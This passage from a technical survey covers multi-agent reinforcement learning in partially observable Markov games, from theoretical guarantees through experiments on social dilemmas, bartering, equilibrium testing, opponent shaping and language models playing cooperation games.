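| One-bit messages | A unique best approximate equilibrium in deterministic policies | State, own action, own reward, others' bits | The one with the highest welfare | Logarithmic regret plus an exploration term; huge constants |
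| Independent chains | Private transitions | Own state, action, reward | CCE; Nash with variational stability | Average regret of about 1/√T |
| Weakly revealing POMGs | Joint observations distinguish hidden states | One program sees all observations and actions | Nash, correlated or CCE | Polynomial samples for few agents; inefficient computation |
| Information sharing | Cooperative, informative observations | Own and shared observations | Nash | Quasi-polynomial, but exponential in the number of agents |
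| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Private transitions, potential rewards, filter stability | Own observations, actions, rewards | Nash | Quasi-polynomial |

### Which POMGs remain outside

Of the results for noisy private observations, only Jordan and Kamgarpour's lets the agents learn independently, and its assumptions exclude most of the POMGs described so far. The most restrictive assumption is that agents cannot affect each other's states. This excludes Hansen and colleagues' channel game, where two messages sent at once collide and stay in their queues. It also excludes the caregivers, who can both change whether the baby is hungry, the berry gatherers, who can eat berries that others would have eaten, and Littman's soccer players, who can block each other's moves. The transmission game above meets this assumption because a collision reduces both users' rewards but doesn't change either packet's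 chance of getting through. The two robots also meet it because they can occupy the same square.

An agent's observations cannot depend on the other agents either. A car at a junction could observe its own position but not the other cars. Agents cannot signal to each other, even when they share a reward, because a signal is an observation that depends on another agent's action.

An agent can learn from its rewards what the others are doing. For example, a user that loses the extra 0.35 knows that the other user also transmitted. But the theorem covers only policies and deviations that do not react to rewards, so an agent that did react to them might gain by leaving the equilibrium. The usual solution is to include the reward in the observation, but that would break the rule that observations depend only on the agent's own state.

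The potential condition rules out matching pennies and most other zero-sum games. Filter stability rules out tasks in which an agent must remember an early clue for a long time. It also requires noisy observations and states that change readily, whereas the weakly revealing condition requires informative observations. Jordan and Kamgarpour suggest extending their approach to two-player zero-sum games and to correlated equilibria in games without a potential.

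## Training agents in these games without a guarantee, 2017 to 2026

In most POMGs where self-interested agents see part of a shared world and their actions change it for one another, no theorem guarantees the result of training. Researchers train neural-network agents in these games anyway and measure what the agents learn to do.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners in two grid games. Each agent used a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. An agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and its policy used only the latest view.

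In Gathering, the players collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising the bonus for joint captures or widening the radius led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and hunting together or by having the wolf that found the prey wait for the other.

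Leibo and colleagues also tested whether these games were social dilemmas. In a two-action matrix game, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R ("greed") or P > S ("fear") holds. The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with R = −1, P = −3, T = 0 and S = −5, meets all these conditions.

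To build such a matrix for Gathering, they took policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then played sampled policies against each other and averaged the rewards. Most of the resulting dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced games with only greed (Chicken) and games with only fear (Stag Hunt).

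The matrix includes only the policies that training produced. It can show that a cooperator would gain by switching to one of the trained defecting policies, but it cannot rule out that some policy outside the matrix would do better than both.

In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that discounted the future less defected more, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of each behaviour, since aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A matrix game cannot represent this difference in difficulty, because cooperating and defecting are equally easy to choose.

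This was their main argument for studying dilemmas as Markov games. They wanted to describe the social effects of a given learning rule, not to find the best rule, so they treated the non-stationarity each agent faces as a realistic feature of the model. They plotted these effects but did not state how many training runs each plot averages.

### A useful taboo and a pointless one

Köster and colleagues used their berry game to study how groups learn to enforce rules. The grid is 33 by 12 squares, and each player sees a 15 by 15 window around itself. One of the 24 types of berry is poisonous. Each population has 12 learners, eight of which play in each 1,000-step episode. Each learns by policy gradient from its own rewards and has a recurrent network to remember earlier observations.

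Players can punish each other with a beam that takes 20 points from the player who fires it and 35 from the player it hits. The researchers compared populations with no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Eating a taboo berry marks a player, and hitting a marked player earns 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The environment's rules set which berries are taboo, but the agents have to learn to punish and to comply.

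Without a taboo, the populations never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first became good at hitting marked players and then began to avoid the berries that led to marking. Adding a second, pointless taboo made them even better at avoiding the poison, probably because it gave them more early practice at punishing.

Adding a second taboo also raised the group's total reward, but only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the populations with one and two taboos in each. The difference was significant in two periods after correction for ten comparisons (uncorrected p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003). Judging by the degrees of freedom in these tests, they compared 30 populations, a large number for this kind of experiment.

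### A market for fruit

In the bartering game of Johanson and colleagues, five apple farmers and five banana farmers share a map of fruit trees. An apple farmer standing at a ripe tree always harvests apples but has only a 5% chance per step of harvesting bananas. It earns 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. These numbers are reversed for banana farmers. Each agent sees a 15 by 15 patch of the map, mostly in front of it, along with its own stock of fruit, its hunger and any offers made within four squares, such as two apples for one banana. If two nearby agents make compatible offers, the environment swaps the fruit.

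The researchers trained each population of 16 agents for an average of 800 million steps per agent. The agents shared no network parameters, and each learned from its own rewards with V-MPO. This algorithm repeatedly estimates the value of the agent's current policy and makes actions that did better than expected more likely.

The rewards do not determine the price, because an apple farmer gains even at the worst price for it, giving up three apples worth a total of 3 points to it for a banana worth 8. With equal numbers of apple and banana trees, the most common trade went from one apple for one banana to two for two, then briefly to three apples for two bananas, and finally to three for three. With twice as many apple trees, the population settled on three apples for two bananas.

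Johanson and colleagues then varied the number of each kind of tree from one fifth to five times the default. The price of apples fell as apple trees became more common. It rose when there were more banana trees, and the agents responded by growing more apples. Textbook supply and demand curves predict changes in these directions. Each setting had only one population, so any single price could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the trend across settings.

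The result depends on the design of the game and the agents. With an older policy-gradient algorithm, the agents mostly earned the lowest possible reward. Sensible trading also failed to emerge under several other mechanisms that gave the agents less help completing an exchange.

### What a flat learning curve means

Researchers usually judge that training has converged when average rewards stop changing and runs with different random seeds end at similar levels. Johanson and colleagues call the behaviour at that point an equilibrium, in the economist's sense of a market that has settled down. A Nash equilibrium is a stronger condition, because it requires that no agent could gain by changing its policy on its own, even to one that the agents have never tried.

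Rewards can stop changing because the agents have stopped discovering anything new. In a fruit market where everyone earns the lowest possible reward, for example, any agent could still gain by picking and eating fruit. Rewards can also look steady while policies keep changing, as in matching pennies, where the players circle the equilibrium and their average reward stays at zero. Stable behavior may also be temporary. Some of Köster and colleagues' populations with a single taboo learned to punish accurately but later went back to hitting unmarked players in large numbers.

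If runs with different seeds agree, the result is repeatable, but every run may share the same weakness. For example, neither of Littman's Q-learning soccer players won a game against the challenger trained to beat it.

### Training a challenger

A more direct test is to freeze all the agents except one and train a replacement for that one with the same reward. If the replacement earns more, the old policies were not an equilibrium, and the difference is a lower bound on what the original agent could have gained by changing its policy. If it earns no more, either no better policy exists or training failed to find one.

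In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this test to a learning rule. They freeze the rule while an agent uses it to learn, and train an exploiter to score as high as possible against that agent. They then add the exploiter to the rule's training opponents and repeat the process. In repeated matching pennies, where a player scores 1 or −1 each round, six iterations lowered the rule's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

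The result of such a test depends heavily on the adversary. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained two agents together in a game that rewards them for collecting coins of the same colour. The pair scored 0.98. One kind of adversary reduced the score only to 0.96, but another reduced it to 0.16.

These adversaries try to lower their partner's reward, whereas a test for equilibrium requires a challenger that tries to raise its own reward. The two aims coincide in a zero-sum game. In a common-reward game, an adversary that lowers its partner's reward lowers its own equally, so its success shows that the partner copes badly with unfamiliar behaviour but does not disprove an equilibrium. In one layout of Overcooked, a game about two cooks in a shared kitchen, agents trained together scored 240, and an adversary reduced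 that to 4.6. The trained cook had learned to pass its partner clockwise, so when the adversary went anticlockwise, they blocked each other.

### Unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that DeepMind released in 2021, provides a standard test of how agents perform when their partners change. Researchers train agents in one of the games and then, without further training, place them among agents they have never met.

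Lauffer and colleagues ran a similar test in an Overcooked kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other. They trained five pairs with a small bonus for random behaviour and five with a larger one. Agents from different runs worked well together within each group but could not work together at all across groups, so testing only one group would have missed the incompatibility.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) limits each cook's view to a 5 by 5 area, so a cook often loses sight of its partner. The researchers tested every method with the same 12 partners, which have different preferences about how to work. A method that predicts the partner's intentions scored best.

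Doing well with new partners and being in equilibrium are separate properties. In the game of matching A or B, for example, a policy can be part of one equilibrium and still fail with a partner that learned a different equilibrium.

### Independent PPO and centralized critics

Many of these experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. A second network, the critic, predicts the agent's return, and training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than predicted. In independent PPO, each critic receives only its own agent's observations, while a centralized critic receives all the agents' observations and, in some methods, their actions. Only training requires the critic, so the agents can still act on their own observations afterwards.

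MADDPG (2017) and COMA (2018) were influential early methods with centralized critics. In 2020, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO matched or beat leading centralized methods on a set of StarCraft battles. Chao Yu and colleagues then got similarly strong results with MAPPO, which is PPO with a centralized critic. The agents in these games shared a reward, so the results do not show which approach works better when agents have individual rewards.

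Independent PPO was still a standard choice for self-interested agents in 2025. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, used it to train four agents in a world modelled on Minecraft. Each agent earns a point for each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe, and a little for staying healthy. The agents achieved less when all four shared a reward, probably because it was harder to tell whose actions had earned it. With individual rewards, they still helped each other by accident. More than 90% of the time that an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it, compared with the 75% expected if agents picked among the four agents' tables at random.

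In *Phi-Actor-Critic*, Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) compare their centralized method with MAPPO, MADDPG, COMA and another centralized method, QMIX, but not with independent PPO. These two papers leave open whether a centralized critic helps in general-sum games.

Giving a critic more information can improve its predictions, but it doesn't change the agents' incentives if each agent is still trained to maximize its own reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Lee, Lelli and colleagues used, MAPPO and MADDPG both tended towards mutual defection.

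### Opponent shaping

An independent learner ignores the fact that its partners are learning. Opponent shaping exploits it, by choosing behaviour for its effect on what the others will learn. The first such method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary policy-gradient agent with parameters θ₁ tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise its value after the opponent's next gradient step, of size η:

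V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂V₂/∂θ₂).

The opponent's step depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence it.

Matching pennies shows the effect. As before, let x and y be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2, so that V₁ = 4xy and V₂ = −4xy. Player 2's next step changes y by −4ηx. Player 1 therefore tries to raise 4x(y − 4ηx), whose derivative with respect to x is 4y − 32ηx. The new term, −32ηx, pulls x back towards zero. If both players do this with step sizes of 0.05, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 6% per step, whereas it grew by 2% with ordinary gradient steps of the same size.

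Player 1 has to know player 2's rewards to calculate the extra term, so the dynamics are not uncoupled and Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem does not apply to them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists further drawbacks: the agent must also know the opponent's learning rule, relies on second derivatives that are hard to estimate from samples, and looks only one step ahead.

M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), introduced in 2022, uses a longer horizon by treating the whole learning process as a larger game in which each move is a choice of policy for the next episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find choices that increase reward over many episodes.

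Another method, Advantage Alignment, needs no derivative of the opponent's update. Let Aᵢ(t) be agent i's advantage in round t, meaning how much better the joint action was for agent i than expected. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out, the agent replaces this number in its policy gradient with

Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t),

where β sets the strength of the effect. The sum in brackets is positive if agent i has been doing better than expected and negative if it has been doing worse. Suppose an action costs agent i 0.5 and gives its one partner 1, and βγ = 0.5. If the sum in brackets is 2, the action counts as −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent learns to take it more often. If the sum is −2, the action counts as −1.5. The agent therefore learns to be generous when things are going well and harsh when they are not. The method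 can be combined with PPO, and it extends to partial observation and more than two agents. However, when Lee, Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce its published results before a tournament, it did not pass their checks, and they left it out.

Their own learning rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and what the agent observes during play. The rule is a trained network that adjusts the agent's policy after each 20-round match, based on what happened in that match. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they paired an agent using the rule with a plain gradient learner. By the end of 50 matches, the gradient learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%. When they replayed the matches with the agent fixed at its final policy from the start, the gradient learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The gradient learner's earlier cooperation therefore came from the way the agent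 kept changing its policy. Two agents using the rule ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds.

The rule had the best average score of the four methods that played all five games in the tournament, but it did not win every game. In Chicken, when it played M-FOS or another shaping method, usually neither player swerved and both got nothing. In the Coin Game, the only one played on a grid, it learned nothing beyond what an ordinary policy gradient learns.

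### Shaping as a training tool

Lauffer and colleagues use shaping to build better adversaries. Suppose the matching game had a third action, quitting, that made both agents lose 10. An adversary trained to minimize its partner's reward would always quit, and the partner could learn nothing from that. Their method, rational policy gradient, is restricted to adversaries whose policy is a best reply to some possible partner. Quitting is never a best reply, so the adversary would instead choose whichever of A and B its partner chose less often. The partner could protect itself by choosing each half the time, which guarantees it 5 on average.

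To enforce this condition, the method gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary maximizes its own reward when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator differentiates through the adversary's updates, as in LOLA, and steers the adversary towards a policy that does badly with the real partner. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

Researchers also used rational policy gradient to look for different ways of playing the same game. An earlier method trained cooks that scored 240 with their own partner and 1.25 with each other's. The second score was low because the cooks stood in front of the plates to stop unfamiliar partners from finishing a dish, not because their strategies were incompatible, as the scores had suggested. Cooks trained with rational policy gradient scored 240 in both cases, since this kitchen offers few truly different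 strategies.

### Steering towards a better equilibrium

*Phi-Actor-Critic* is for a designer who trains all the agents and wants a correlated equilibrium with a high total reward. It uses swap regret, which measures how much an agent would have gained by playing a different action every time it played a particular one. If every agent's average swap regret tends to zero in a repeated matrix game, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

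A centralized critic estimates, for each alternative action a′, the gain

max{0, Qᵢ(s, a′, a₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)}.

The agents maximize the sum of everyone's Q-values, minus a penalty for each agent's regret. The weight on an agent's penalty rises while its regret is above a chosen limit and falls while it is below.

Lee, Lelli and colleagues tested the method on Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which apples grow back faster when more are nearby, so greedy agents can use up all the apples. The results are averages over five runs. A Gini coefficient of 0 means all agents earned the same.

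| Method | Total reward | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134 | 0.26 |
| MAPPO | 117 | 0.18 |
| QMIX | 94 | 0.40 |

Phi-Actor-Critic earned the most reward, and MAPPO shared its rewards most equally. On an index that combines reward and equality, the methods scored 99.4 and 95.5, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 7.6, so neither was clearly better.

The researchers also report that the agents had little to gain by deviating, but they estimated this gain with the method's own critic. If the critic underestimates the value of an action that the agents rarely try, that error affects both the training and the test. The estimate also covers only changes to one action at a time. Training a separate challenger would be a stronger test.

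### Language models as players

Language models often play these games without any training on them. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in two games, OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, which they formally define as POMGs with hidden rules. In OpenHarvest, apples grow back only if there are other apples nearby, unless they were left to rot. An apple's colour and ripeness determine how many points it earns and how fast it regrows, and there are about 60 million possible sets of rules.

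Five copies of the same model play together. Each copy sees an 11 by 11 area and cannot send messages or see the others' scores. It keeps notes, which the model condenses into lessons at the end of each trial, so its policy depends on its history even though its network's weights never change. Each model plays under three sets of rules, with five trials of up to 400 steps under each set.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. In OpenHarvest, only Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol clearly outperformed a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can. Learning the rules often raised rewards but did not reliably sustain cooperation, and every team eventually ate all the apples. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a shared river, and over time fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning.

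The researchers also mixed different models in one team. A single cooperative agent could keep the river clean enough for everyone, though doing so reduced its own reward. In OpenHarvest, one cooperative agent could not save the apples, because its restraint did not stop the others from eating them.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trains seven agents in Melting Pot's Cleanup, each with its own small set of adjustable parameters, to maximize the team's total reward. This turns Cleanup's social dilemma into a common-reward game.
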